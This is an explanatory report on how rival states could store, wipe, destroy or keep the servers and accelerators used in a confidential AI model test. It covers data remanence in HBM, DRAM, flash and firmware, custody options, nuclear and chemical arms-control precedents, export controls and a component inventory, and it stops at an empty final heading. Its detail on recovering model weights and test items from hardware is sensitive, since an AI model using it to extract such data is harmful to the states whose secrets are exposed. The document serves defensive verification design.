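# Sanitizing and disposing of evaluation hardware after a confidential AI test between states

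## What remains after a confidential test between two states

In a confidential AI test between states, one state lets another examine one of its AI models without handing the model over. The state that owns the model (the model state) brings the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The other state (the testing state) brings the test items, which are the questions, tasks and scoring material it uses to measure what the model can do. The weights and test items go onto the same computers, the model works through the items, and the two governments receive a result in a form they agreed on beforehand, such as a score or a pass.

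After the test, the computers' drives, memory and accelerators (chips, such as GPUs, built for the arithmetic of AI models) may still hold traces of both states' secrets. Someone has to store, wipe or destroy this equipment, and whoever holds a piece of it after the test, its keeper, has time to search it.

Rival governments might want such a test as part of a wider agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of a rule that future frontier models must be tested, before large-scale deployment, for how far they would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. The model state wants to keep its weights secret because a rival that copied them would get the model for nothing. The testing state has its own reasons to keep the test items secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*,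 points out that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself have to contain such knowledge, and that a developer who knows the items in advance can "teach to the test" and produce a model that passes while defeating the test's purpose. A testing state that wants to reuse its items therefore has to protect them after the test as well as before it.

### What exists in late 2026

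As of early December 2026, no government has publicly reported a confidential AI test with a rival, though one could have taken place in secret. Public diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. China and the United States agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would involve much less than running one's own questions on the other side's model. After the Shenzhen summit later that month, Bessent described an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump,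 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his account and does not mention joint testing.

Governments on better terms cooperate more closely, within limits. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the ten members of an international network of government testing institutes, and China is not among them. Britain and Canada were still only "exploring" coordinated evaluations in October, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Some governments already control their own test material. NIST, the US standards institute, has announced a platform that will grade models on exclusive data, as Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

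The technical work has moved faster than the diplomacy. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data from more than one of them. Such experiments depend on hardware features like confidential computing, which shields data from whoever operates the machine processing it. Harack thinks these features are probably good enough for commercial models, but that it might be foolhardy to rely on them if the United States or China tried hard to break them. For secrets that a state would try that hard to get, Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

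*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, places the evaluation environment inside the model state's own data centre so that confidential data never leaves the site. The environment consists of three small clusters of computers with different hardware, software and supply chains. The model state trusts one cluster, the testing state trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. All three are air-gapped, meaning physically separated from outside networks. Optical splitters copy each input to every cluster, each cluster computes the result independently, and nothing leaves unless the outputs agree. Both governments then see the same output. The two sides don't need a chip that both trust, because if a rigged cluster hid extra information in its output,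 that output would not match the others.

Cankaya designed this environment mainly to check records of what a data centre has been running, but it can execute arbitrary programs, so it could also run a suite of test items. Cankaya thinks it could be as small as three server racks. He wants it very strictly guarded because the testing state's devices inside it work directly on weights, training data and customer data, and a leak of even a few bits could matter.

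Cankaya does not address what happens to the three clusters after the test. The draft says that a full design must secure every step of the equipment's life, but leaves the details for later. It covers memory wiping, in which a verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then checks that the data is there, but it discusses this for the servers under monitoring, not for disposing of the evaluation clusters. The omission matters because every cluster will have processed the weights under this design. If each party takes its own cluster home, two foreign parties leave with equipment on which the model ran. If everything stays in the building, the model state acquires the testing state's cluster, along with any test items and screening software left on it.

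There may be time to settle this before anyone needs the answer, because Baker and colleagues list small clusters that both sides can physically secure among the things still to be built.

### Why the end of the test is a separate danger

While the test is running, a thief works under poor conditions. Guards and sensors watch the room, and the only way out for data is a narrow channel that both sides can see. Cankaya builds on a concept from cryptography, the covert adversary, meaning a party that cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. Let *p* be the probability of detection, *C* the cost of exposure and *G* the expected gain from cheating. Deterrence holds as long as

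*p* × *C* > *G*.

The defender can keep adding ways to detect cheating until the inequality holds, and an attacker who slips once is exposed.

The inequality fails after the test because a keeper who takes the equipment to a private laboratory faces a *p* close to zero, so even a very large *C* deters nobody. With no observers and no deadline, the keeper can cut chips open, ruin some while learning how, and store the rest until better instruments exist. Cankaya notes that a state can secretly rehearse attacks on replicas of a verification system, but finds some reassurance in the fact that the real attack must get through all the layers of defence at once. A keeper can rehearse in the same way, and most of those layers no longer apply once the hardware leaves the test room. The only remaining protections are those that travel with the hardware, such as encryption or a completed erasure.

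An air gap can greatly slow the leakage of model weights, but disposal can easily undo that protection. For ordinary monitored servers, Cankaya considers it much more achievable to hold covert signals (radio, sound, fluctuations on the power line) below kilobits per second than to stop them altogether. At one kilobit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leak, but someone could carry a drive holding the same terabyte out of the building in a coat pocket.

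Cankaya's rule is that each side should distrust any chip it did not make itself, even after inspection. Equipment from a hostile supplier could contain hidden memory that is not on any parts list. This memory is of little use inside a well-guarded air gap, because it has almost no way to transmit data, but it becomes useful once the equipment leaves.

The equipment puts the model's weights at risk if the testing state keeps it and the test items at risk if the model state keeps it, so each government would prefer to own it.

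### Where data stays

A server stores data in several kinds of memory, which behave differently when the power goes off. Its main memory is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), in which each bit is a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the machine has to refresh it many times a second. Without power, the bits fade gradually, and they last longer if the memory is cold. Reading them before they are gone is called cold-boot recovery.

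High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also DRAM, in stacks inside the same package as the accelerator. It holds the weights while the model runs because the accelerator has to read them very quickly. A technician can remove an ordinary memory module in seconds, but HBM stays with its accelerator, so the states have to decide what to do with the two together.

SRAM (static random-access memory) sits on the processor die, in caches and registers. It holds each bit in a small loop of transistors and needs no refreshing. A large accelerator typically has only tens of megabytes of SRAM cache. SRAM also loses its contents without power, but a value that stays in the same cells for a long time can age the transistors unevenly and leave an imprint, a lasting physical change that reveals what was there.

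Flash is the memory in solid-state drives and in the small chips that store firmware, a device's built-in software. It stores data as charge trapped behind an insulator, which can remain there for years without power. A flash drive also does not normally overwrite data in place. Its controller writes the new version elsewhere and marks the old one as obsolete, so the old version can survive for some time after the user believes it is gone.

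Engineers call such leftovers data remanence, meaning information that physically remains after deletion or loss of power. Because of remanence, deleting, sanitizing and destroying need to be distinguished. Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in an index and leaves the contents in place until other data replaces them. Sanitizing a device means making recovery infeasible for a stated level of effort. The level matters because a wipe that defeats a commercial recovery firm may not defeat a national laboratory. Destroying a device means physically wrecking it, which does not guarantee sanitization. A drive bent in half may still contain whole flash chips that a laboratory can remove and read.

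### A worked example

A single server might have eight accelerators with 141 GB of HBM each, plus about 2 TB of DRAM and 30 TB of flash. Nvidia's H200 accelerator has this much HBM, and according to AsiaOne, it was the most advanced chip China could buy under US licence in November 2026. Both rivals could therefore own identical hardware and practise on it.

The model has one trillion parameters of 8 bits each, so its weights take up 1 TB. Spread evenly across eight accelerators, they fill 125 GB of the 141 GB on each and leave 16 GB for working data. The test has 5,000 items of 4 KB each, about a page of text per item, for a total of 20 MB.

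| Memory | Capacity | Full copies of the weights that fit | Full copies of the test set that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM (8 × 141 GB) | 1.13 TB | 1 | about 56,000 |
| DRAM | 2 TB | 2 | 100,000 |
| Flash | 30 TB | 30 | 1.5 million |
| Whole server | 33.13 TB | 33 | about 1.66 million |

The weights are fifty thousand times the size of the test set, and they are useful only when nearly complete. A keeper who recovers the contents of one accelerator has an eighth of the numbers and no working model. It is uncertain how complete the weights must be. Developers routinely round weights from 8 bits to 4 with modest losses in quality, so half of the data, if it is the right half, may be almost as good as all of it. A keeper with a large fragment and enough computing power could also try to retrain the missing parts. A few gigabytes out of a terabyte are probably of little use as a model.

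Some of the model state's secrets are small, though. The model's design and the software that runs it are valuable in their own right and may occupy only megabytes. An encryption key can be as short as 32 bytes, and a keeper who already has an encrypted copy of the weights could use the key to decrypt the full terabyte.

There is no safe amount of leakage for test items, because each item is a complete secret. If an item describes a step towards a biological weapon, a single recovered copy is enough to do the harm. Suppose the model state recovers 50 of the 5,000 items (1%, or 200 KB). Memorising the answers would raise its next model's score by at most one percentage point, but the items also show which subjects the testing state cares about, how it phrases its questions and how it scores them. That is enough for the model state to start training models specifically for the test. If the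 testing state learns of the leak but not which items leaked, it has reason to doubt all 5,000.

The test set is much smaller than the weights, so protecting it requires a much more thorough erasure. If the two states can confirm that 99.9% of the server's memory no longer holds anything secret, the unverified remainder is 33 GB. That is room for only about 3% of the weights, which should reassure the model state, but it is also room for more than 1,600 copies of the entire test set. At 99.9999%, the remainder is 33 MB, which is still larger than the test set. To rule out a single surviving test item on grounds of space alone, the remainder would have to be smaller than 4 KB, or about one part in eight billion of the server's memory. If the model state keeps the machine, a wipe that protects the weights well can therefore leave the testing state with no assurance that its test set is gone.

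## Agreeing in advance who keeps the equipment

The two governments need to agree who keeps the equipment before any of it enters the test room, since how much 33 GB of unverified memory matters depends on who holds the machine afterwards. If they put it off, they will bargain on unequal terms, because in Cankaya's design all three clusters stand in the model state's data centre and the model state keeps everything until the talks end.

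### Five rules for custody

Governments can choose among five rules, and they can apply different rules to different components.

| Rule | Secret at risk | Who gains usable hardware | What someone has to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model state keeps everything | Test items | Model state | The testing state checks that no item survives |
| The testing state takes its equipment home | Weights on what leaves, test items on what stays | Testing state, which recovers its own | The model state checks what leaves, the testing state what stays |
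| A third party keeps it | Both | Third party | Both check the third party's honesty and security |
| Joint custody | Neither, while the store stays shut | Nobody | Both keep checking that nobody has opened the store |
| Destruction | Neither, if it is thorough | Nobody | Both check that the right parts went in and nothing readable came out |

If the model state keeps all the equipment, its weights never leave the building and it needs no proof that they were erased. The testing state, however, must be sure that no test items remain on the equipment. It will probably worry more about the model state's cluster than its own, because the model state chose every chip in that cluster and would know about any hidden memory. The full test set in the worked example would fit on the kind of chip that normally stores a server's firmware. The testing state might still accept this rule if it plans to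 retire the items anyway. It would then have to write a new test each time, but leftover copies would do little harm unless they contained dangerous knowledge.

Returning all equipment to its owner after the test puts both states' secrets at risk. The testing state's equipment will still hold the model's weights unless someone has erased them. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so the testing state could hide one in its equipment and take the whole model home. The model state therefore has to check that the known memory is empty and that there is no other memory. The testing state's secrets are also at risk, because the test items also ran on the model state's cluster, which stays behind.

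A third party could search the equipment for both secrets. If the erasure failed, it might obtain a frontier model and the accelerators to run it. Both states would have to trust its honesty and its ability to keep out the other side's spies, which is a lot to ask of a small neutral country. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". A storage site is easier to secure than a data centre because nothing has to run there, but it has to stay secure for much longer.

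In joint custody, the equipment sits in a store that neither state can open without the other. Neither state can use the hardware, which loses value as newer chips appear, and the checking never ends. The store must stand on some state's territory, and that state can send in soldiers to seize the equipment. Seals and cameras would reveal a seizure but not prevent it. In the inequality *p* × *C* > *G*, the probability of detection, *p*, is therefore close to one, and the arrangement holds only if exposure would harm the seizing state more than the secret would benefit it. The model state's risk falls over time because weights lose value as better models come out, but a test item that describes a step towards a biological weapon may stay dangerous for decades.

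Destroying the hardware ends the custody problem, but neither side can reuse it. Both sides still have to confirm that the accelerators being shredded are the ones that ran the test, since whoever is holding them could substitute a spare and keep the original.

All of these rules still require verification. For states that intend to repeat the test, a sequence looks more workable than any single rule: joint custody from the moment the test ends, then erasure, then return or destruction of each part, depending on how convincing its erasure was.

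### Why neither side can safely inspect the equipment afterwards

The model state and the testing state each have good reason to inspect the other's cluster for hidden memory, altered firmware and radios. Before the test, an inspector can open the cases, read every chip and even cut some units apart, because the equipment holds no secrets yet apart from its own design.

After the test, the same inspection could expose secrets. To confirm that an accelerator has no hidden storage, an inspector has to open it, connect instruments and read any memory that responds. A thief looking for the weights would do the same, and an observer could not tell the two apart. Even an honest inspector may come across the other side's secret by accident. Erasing everything first would help, but the inspector wants to look inside because they doubt that the erasure was complete.

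In an AI test, both states' secrets pass through the same memory, so a private inspection by either state exposes the other's secrets. A state could inspect the machine alone if the only secrets on it were its own.

This means the thorough inspection has to happen before the test. Someone could alter the equipment between the inspection and the test, so seals and guards have to protect it during that time. An inspector who handles the machine could also damage it or plant something in it. Both states can avoid this second risk by inspecting identical units that never take part in the test. The supplier delivers more units than the test needs, and the other side chooses at random which ones to use and which to take to its own laboratory. The random choice prevents the supplier from making sure that rigged units go to the test and clean ones go to the laboratory.

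The odds are easy to work out. Suppose the server needs eight accelerators and the supplier delivers *N*, one of which it has rigged. The other side picks eight for the test and dissects the rest. The rigged accelerator ends up in the test with probability

8 / *N*.

With 16 accelerators, that chance is one half. To reduce it to 5%, the supplier would have to deliver 160, and the inspectors would destroy 152 of them. One half may still be good enough, because a supplier with a 50% chance of being exposed is in a much worse position than a keeper working alone in a private laboratory.

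These figures assume that dissection always detects tampering. If it detects only one in ten rigged units, a supplier that rigs all 16 has a 43% chance of getting through eight dissections undetected (0.9 to the eighth power). Every accelerator in the test would then be rigged. The value of spare units therefore depends mostly on how well anyone can examine them.

Some checks remain safe after the test because they read no data. The two sides can count the parts together, compare serial numbers and examine the seals.

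### The 1990 protocol on nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a version of this problem when they agreed to measure each other's nuclear explosions. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, prohibited underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons. It entered into force only in December 1990, with a protocol that let each side bring its own instruments to the other's test site. If the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, the visitors could lay sensing cables in a hole near the bomb and record how the shock wave spread. The host wanted to be sure that the cables and recorders picked up nothing else about the weapon. It was thus in the position of the model state, with a rival's electronics close to its secret. (Confusingly, the protocol's term for the host is the "Testing Party".)

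Most of the inspection took place before the explosion. The visitors first sent a sample set of equipment with an inventory and electrical diagrams, and the host had up to 45 days to examine it and object to any component. For each test, the visitors then delivered two identical sets of recording equipment in sealed containers. The host chose one set for use and put its own seals on it, then took the other away and could inspect it alone for up to 30 days. For the sensing cables, the host randomly mixed the items from both sets in front of the visitors, then chose one of the two new sets. When the visitors brought only one set, the host could inspect it alone before use, and the visitors then had a few days to certify in writing that it still worked or to report damage.

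At the test site, both sides sealed the recording rooms whenever the visitors were away. The host also supplied a device, of a type both sides had approved, to interrupt any cable signal unrelated to measuring the yield.

After the explosion, the visitors and hosts entered the recording room together, and the visitors recovered the recordings and made two identical copies. The host picked one, and the other was the only data the visitors kept. Everyone then left at the same time, and the visitors could not access their equipment again until the host returned it. The host could inspect the equipment alone for 30 days and cut out and keep up to 150 metres of some of the cables. It had to return the rest within five days of finishing the inspection, in the same condition as when it received it. Under the protocol, erasing the information in the equipment's memories did not count as damage.

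The visiting state therefore owned the equipment and got it back, but only after the host had a chance to wipe it. The host did not need its rival to prove that the data was gone, because it could erase the data itself by any method that left the equipment intact. An AI agreement could protect the weights in the same way, by letting the model state wipe the testing state's cluster before returning it. But the rule would not protect the test items, because it would give the model state a month alone with a cluster that had held them. This was less of a problem for the Soviet and American recorders, which held hardly any secrets of their owners, who had already handed over the diagrams.

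The protocol also let the visitors store equipment on the host's territory, under conditions that both sides agreed on, and use it again in a later test. The host could inspect it again only after that later use. Two states that plan a series of AI tests could do something similar with a sealed cluster and avoid a new round of dissection each time.

### Chemical weapons inspections

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors carry instruments from one country to the next, so a careless inspector could take one plant's secrets into another.

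The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, limits what inspectors take away to the minimum that verification requires. They may not record unrelated information they come across, and documents needed only for one plant can stay locked up there. The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2019) applies this to particularly sensitive material, such as process diagrams, site plans and the results of on-site analyses. Inspectors can consult this material during the visit and leave it behind.

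The OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010) requires digital cameras to store their pictures on a removable medium and to retain no data once it is taken out. Laptops must also have removable storage, and inspectors must be able to clear a satellite positioning receiver's memory when they leave. The most detailed rules cover the gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, a machine that identifies the chemicals in a sample. Its data storage must be separable from its control electronics, and it may contain no hidden storage. It must be possible to leave everything in its non-volatile memory (memory that keeps data without power) at the site in the joint custody of the OPCW and the inspected state. Its software can also limit the display to whether relevant chemicals are present.

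Each government may examine the listed items well before inspectors use them on its territory. It can refuse any item it did not get the chance to examine.

The OPCW keeps its instruments, while the inspected state can insist that sensitive data stay behind. An AI agreement could treat solid-state drives the same way, since a technician can remove them from a server. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) can't be removed from an accelerator, so the custody rules would have to treat the whole accelerator, usually the most valuable part of the machine, as a data medium.

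The OPCW specification for seals requires that rebuilding a broken seal without leaving a trace take more than 150 hours, or a little over six days. Two states that held the equipment in joint custody and relied on such seals alone would have to check their store at least every six days. With cameras and guards, they could check less often.

OPCW inspectors divide each sample into eight portions and give one to the inspected state as a reference, according to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB*. That state then has its own evidence if a dispute arises later. As a similar safeguard in an AI test, each side could keep a sealed copy of the equipment inventory and the erasure records, provided that neither contains any weights or test items.

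An international organisation might also be the third party that keeps the equipment. The OPCW annex provides for investigations of leaks and a commission to settle disputes over them, but it exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches by its staff. States that handed frontier weights to such an organisation would probably want better terms, though it is hard to see what compensation could make up for a copied model.

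### Instruments for measuring warheads

Research on verifying nuclear disarmament comes closer to the AI case, because the measuring instrument itself collects secret information. An inspector wants to know whether a container holds a real warhead, but a warhead's radiation reveals details of its design. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. They developed information barriers, electronics that process the full measurement internally and show the inspector only a simple result, such as a green or red light.

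Britain and Norway later jointly designed an information barrier in the UK-Norway Initiative. They kept it simple and cheap so that the two sides could build several copies, choose some at random for use and take others away to examine. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a similar instrument around the 6502, a processor from 1975 with about 3,500 transistors. The chip was designed for 1970s home computers, so its designers had no reason to build in a way to spy on warhead inspections, and its circuits are large enough to study under a microscope.

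In warhead verification schemes of this kind, an instrument that has measured a real warhead normally stays with the host, so the inspecting state has to rely on the copies it examined beforehand. It can accept this because the used instrument contains none of the inspecting state's secrets. In an AI test, the testing state would give up much more by leaving behind a cluster that had held its test items.

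### Where the comparison with AI hardware fails

The arms-control methods work best with electronics that the other side can fully understand, and modern accelerators are far too complex for that. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, there is no known way to image a leading chip's tens of billions of transistors, spread over dozens of layers, without destroying the chip, and no known way to prove that two chips are identical. An inspector who has dissected 152 accelerators and found them clean can therefore make only a statistical guess about the eight used in the test.

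Harack and colleagues point out that random inspection might seriously hinder an attack that needs many altered chips, but can't guard against one that needs only a single altered chip. Hidden memory in one of the eight accelerators would probably capture only an eighth of the weights, but it could capture every test item if the items pass through all eight. Dissecting spares therefore protects the model state more than it protects the testing state.

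The two states could try to solve this by watching the chips being made. Harack and colleagues expect strong resistance, because designers such as Nvidia and manufacturers such as TSMC would risk revealing trade secrets that their governments also regard as a security matter. Simpler chips are easier to inspect but would run a large model very slowly, if at all. They may still be good enough for the small devices around the accelerators, such as those that compare the clusters' outputs or check a memory wipe. If both sides can inspect those devices thoroughly, they don't need to trust the accelerators as much.

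The two states also cannot count on the chips' built-in security. Scher and Thiergart warn, as Harack does, that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

Stolen model weights would also be easier to use than a stolen warhead design. An information barrier that fails may reveal how a warhead is built, but the thief would still need plutonium and a factory to make one. Weights need no further manufacturing, so a thief with suitable computers can run them the same day.

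### Whether the accelerators may lawfully stay

Accelerators are also strategic goods, and US export rules can apply to US-designed ones anywhere in the world. China can buy the H200 under US licence, so an H200 can lawfully stay there after a test if a licence covers it. A more advanced accelerator could stay only with special authorisation from the US government.

An existing licence may not be enough even for an H200. Licences typically specify who may use the chips and for what, and moving a chip to a different user in the same country can require new approval. Permission for a Chinese cloud company to buy H200s would not automatically allow a Chinese government laboratory to keep one that an American team brought for a test.

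Export controls affect custody differently depending on where the test takes place. If the United States tests a Chinese model in China and brings its own cluster, leaving the cluster behind amounts to transferring the chips to a Chinese user, which requires permission. Joint custody in China also requires permission, because the chips remain in the country even if nobody can use them. If China tests an American model in the United States, taking its cluster home counts as an export, even if China made the chips, because US rules cover any goods physically in the country. Shipping the equipment to a neutral third country may require another approval. Destroying the equipment at the end of the test avoids these problems, but bringing it into the country still requires permission.

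The simplest way to reduce the legal difficulty is to run the test on hardware that the rival can already buy. Neither side then gains a new capability, and both can obtain plenty of spare units to dissect. However, this limits the choice of hardware, and Cankaya wants the three clusters to have different hardware and supply chains so that a single flaw or hidden alteration cannot affect all of them. Older chips might also be too slow or have too little memory for the newest models.

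Scher and Thiergart see export controls as useful for verification because they concentrate computing power in fewer countries. Three racks of accelerators would hardly change that distribution, but the controls are still a legal obstacle, and the United States has revised its chip rules for China repeatedly since 2022. Officials should obtain written authorisation for every permitted outcome before the equipment moves. The authorisation should also cover a dispute that leaves the equipment stuck in the wrong country.

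### What the agreement should contain

An agreement needs at least the following clauses:

- Ownership of every item before, during and after the test, with an inventory that both sides sign. Ownership and custody can differ, since a state may own a cluster that it has agreed never to take home.
- A keeper for each type of component. The clause should also cover parts that fail and come out during the test, because a broken drive may still hold readable data.
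- Terms for inspection before the test: how many spare units each side supplies, who chooses among them, how long the inspectors have and whether they may destroy what they examine. Once the secrets are on the equipment, neither side may inspect it alone unless the other agrees that its own data are gone.
- Deadlines for erasure and for final disposition, with joint custody from the end of the test until then. The 30 days for inspection and five days for return in the 1990 protocol are a reasonable starting point, though erasing a modern server and checking the result could take longer.
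- The proof of erasure that each side will receive, with separate limits for the weights and the test items. The clause should also state, as the 1990 protocol did, that erasing memory does not count as damage.
- A division of costs for spare units, guards, storage and destroyed hardware. If one side pays for everything, it has a reason to skimp on the spares and the guards.
- Export authorisations from every government involved, valid for each outcome that the agreement permits.
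- A procedure for objections. While a dispute lasts, the equipment should stay sealed, with neither side entering the store alone. If the two sides can't settle it by a fixed date, the equipment should go to joint destruction, so that the state with the store on its territory gains nothing by stalling. A state might then object merely to have a rival's expensive chips destroyed, which is a reason to make the objector pay for them if its complaint proves unfounded.

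## Listing every part that could still hold a secret

The two states handle each part according to an inventory that both sign, so a part missing from it will probably leave the test room unwiped. They should write the inventory before the test, while they can still open the equipment. For each part, they need to record the type of memory and its capacity, whether its contents survive a loss of power, and whether the test could write secrets there. They also need to record whether the owner can address all of the memory, meaning that its software can read and write every location, because the owner cannot overwrite a location it cannot address.

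### What manufacturers disclose

Server makers already produce something close to such a list, called a statement of volatility. It lists the memory chips in a product and shows which ones keep data without power. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XE8545, a 2021 server with four accelerators, includes even the controllers inside the power supplies. It also gives the label printed beside each chip on the circuit board, so an inspector can find it. The support page for Dell's *PowerEdge XE9680L*, which has eight accelerators, has a similar statement from April 2025.

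Dell's statements leave out most optional parts, and the one for the XE8545 does not cover the accelerators. Other documents are available only on request. An NVIDIA employee told a customer to open a support case to get the letters for two network cards, in Benny's *Letter of Vloatility* on NVIDIA's developer forum. HPE refers customers to its sales staff, according to the forum thread *Certificate/Letters of Volatility*.

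Manufacturers also use the terms "volatile" and "non-volatile" inconsistently. Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility (SOV)* (2023) labels a server's processors non-volatile, but lists disconnecting mains power and removing the battery for five minutes as the way to clear them. Dell labels its processors volatile.

A bigger problem is that the statements describe normal use by an honest owner. BCM's *Statement of Volatility for HPM-GNRUAA-A1R Product* lists two 64 MB firmware chips and marks both as holding no user data, which stops being true if someone deliberately puts data there. Dell states that user programs cannot write to an 8 GB flash chip on the drive controller, but the chip is there to save cached data when the power fails. Rival states should therefore take "no user data" to mean only that the manufacturer did not intend the part to hold any.

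The two sides can check the statements against the machine. NVIDIA's user guide for its eight-accelerator DGX B300 server (2025) shows how to request a list of all the firmware in the machine, and its example list has 66 entries. An entry with no matching line in the inventory suggests that a part was left out. The inspectors can then open a spare unit and match each chip on the boards to a line in the inventory. This will not reliably find memory that a supplier has hidden inside another chip.

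### The inventory

The table below combines data from several products. The capacities of the accelerator memory, main memory and drives come from the DGX B300, and most of the small controllers listed come from the XE8545. Anyone sanitizing a server needs the figures for their own machine.

| Part | Type of memory | Typical capacity | Survives power loss? | Could the test write secrets there? | Can the owner address all of it? |
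|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | HBM | 8 × 288 GB | No, it fades | Yes | Nearly all |
| Accelerator and processor caches | SRAM | Tens of MB per chip | No, apart from imprints | Yes | No, the hardware manages them |
| Accelerator configuration memory | Flash, fuses | Usually megabytes | Yes | Only deliberately | No |
| Main memory | DRAM | 2–4 TB | No, it fades | Yes | All but the part the operating system occupies |
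| Drives | Flash | 34.6 TB | Yes | Yes | No, the drive keeps spare areas to itself |
| Drive controller card | DRAM, flash | 4 GB, 8 GB | The flash does | Yes | No |
| BIOS (start-up firmware) | Flash | 32–64 MB | Yes | Only deliberately | Yes, with an external programmer |
| Management controller | DRAM, flash | 64 MB, 8 GB | The flash does | Yes | Not completely |
| Key-storage chip (TPM) | EEPROM | 128 bytes | Yes | Yes, keys | No |
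| Simple network card | SRAM, flash | Megabytes | The flash does | Yes, in passing traffic | In part |
| Network card with its own computer | DRAM, flash | 128 GB drive | The flash does | Yes | Mostly, as a separate computer |
| Network switch | SRAM, DRAM, flash | Varies | The flash does | Yes | Uncertain |
| Power, cooling and panel controllers | Flash | 8–256 KB | Yes | Only deliberately | No |
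| Observing equipment | DRAM, drives | Up to many TB | The drives do | Yes | Depends on the device |

NVIDIA's instructions for securely deleting data from the B300 cover only its solid-state drives, so a technician who followed them exactly would not sanitize any of the other parts in the table.

The management controller is a small computer, on its own board or on the motherboard, that lets administrators control the server remotely. It runs whenever the machine has power, even when the server is off. On the B300, it can relay the screen and attach remote storage, and the main operating system can open a network connection to it, so a program running during the test could copy data into it. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for a different server, the PowerEdge XR11, says users cannot completely clear the controller's 4 MB flash chip, which sits next to 8 GB of other flash.

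Some network cards are computers themselves. The B300 contains two NVIDIA BlueField-3 cards, which have their own processor cores. According to NVIDIA's guide, the card also has a 128 GB solid-state drive, further flash memory and a management controller. An inspector who assumed that a network card held only a few megabytes of firmware would miss enough space for an eighth of the weights. Switches are harder to assess. samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, a report on wiping experiments with H200 accelerators, leaves open how to wipe a data centre's switches.

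Software can also lose the ability to overwrite parts of an accelerator's memory. According to an NVIDIA advisory on its Hopper accelerators, a diagnostic program can permanently disable faulty memory channels by burning fuses, after which the chip works normally with the remaining memory. The contents of the disabled channels fade once the power is off, but the other side will find less memory than the specification lists and may question what happened to the rest. The agreement should forbid this repair between the start of the test and the end of the erasure.

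Even a power supply belongs on the list. According to Dell's statement, software can write to the controllers in the XE8545's power supplies, and a 64 KB controller has room for 16 test items.

Equipment that monitors the test may hold more secret data than the server does. VIAVI publishes a statement of volatility for a series of network recorders, which save traffic so that engineers can study it later. Each of the B300's eight main network ports runs at 800 gigabits per second, fast enough to send a terabyte of model weights past a recorder in ten seconds. Cameras that can see a screen, technicians' laptops and the devices that compare the clusters' outputs all need their own lines in the inventory.

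Parts that fail during the test also belong on the list. Under an ordinary warranty, the customer sends them back to the manufacturer. NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2023) describes a paid service that lets owners of two earlier DGX servers keep failed parts, because these may still contain sensitive data. One version covers only drives, and the other covers every component. The states should buy the full version or give up the warranty.

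### Indirect copies

Software copies data to places that the people running a test never chose. When main memory fills up, the operating system moves some of the data in it to a swap file on a drive. When the operating system fails, it may write a crash dump, a copy of some or all of its memory for diagnosing the failure. NVIDIA's *DGX A100 System User Guide* (2022) describes a crash dump feature for an older server in the DGX line. Swap files and crash dumps can both contain test items or pieces of the weights.

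Logs can also be stored in several places. The program that passes questions to the model may record each question and answer. The management controller keeps a separate log of hardware events, and Dell's XE8545 stores a copy of that log on a 4 MB chip in the front control panel. The hardware log should contain only temperatures and faults, but the copy shows that logged data can be stored away from the component that recorded it.

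Language models produce a much larger kind of copy. While a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in a key-value cache, so that it does not have to process the whole text again for each word of its answer. Take a model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 numbers of 2 bytes per layer for each token. It needs

80 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 330 KB per token.

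A 4 KB test item is about 1,000 tokens, so its cache takes up about 330 MB, sixteen times the size of the entire test set's text. The caches for all 5,000 items would take up 1.6 TB. Software that keeps them for reuse may move older ones from the accelerators to main memory and then to drives.

The model state can turn these numbers back into text. In a typical model, the first layer's entries depend only on the token and its position. The model state has the weights, so it can calculate the entry for every possible token and look for matches. A search for readable text would miss the questions, even though they could still be recovered.

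The model's other intermediate results, its activations, usually stay in accelerator memory for a fraction of a second. But debugging tools can save them to a drive, so the two sides should agree on which tools to install.

Storage equipment also makes its own copies of data. According to samdorey, most 1 TB drives use about 30 GB of their space as a fast cache. Data arrives there first and moves to the main area later, which can leave two copies. The B300 mirrors its boot drive, so a swap file on it exists twice. The server's standard software also includes a program that manages a cache on local drives, typically for files read over the network, so weights that the model state deliberately kept on a remote store could end up on the server's own drives.

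The XE8545's drive controller holds recent data in DRAM, which normally loses its contents without power. If the power fails, though, the controller copies that data into its 8 GB of flash. Unplugging a server with such a controller could therefore preserve the last test items instead of erasing them.

### Data left for the next user

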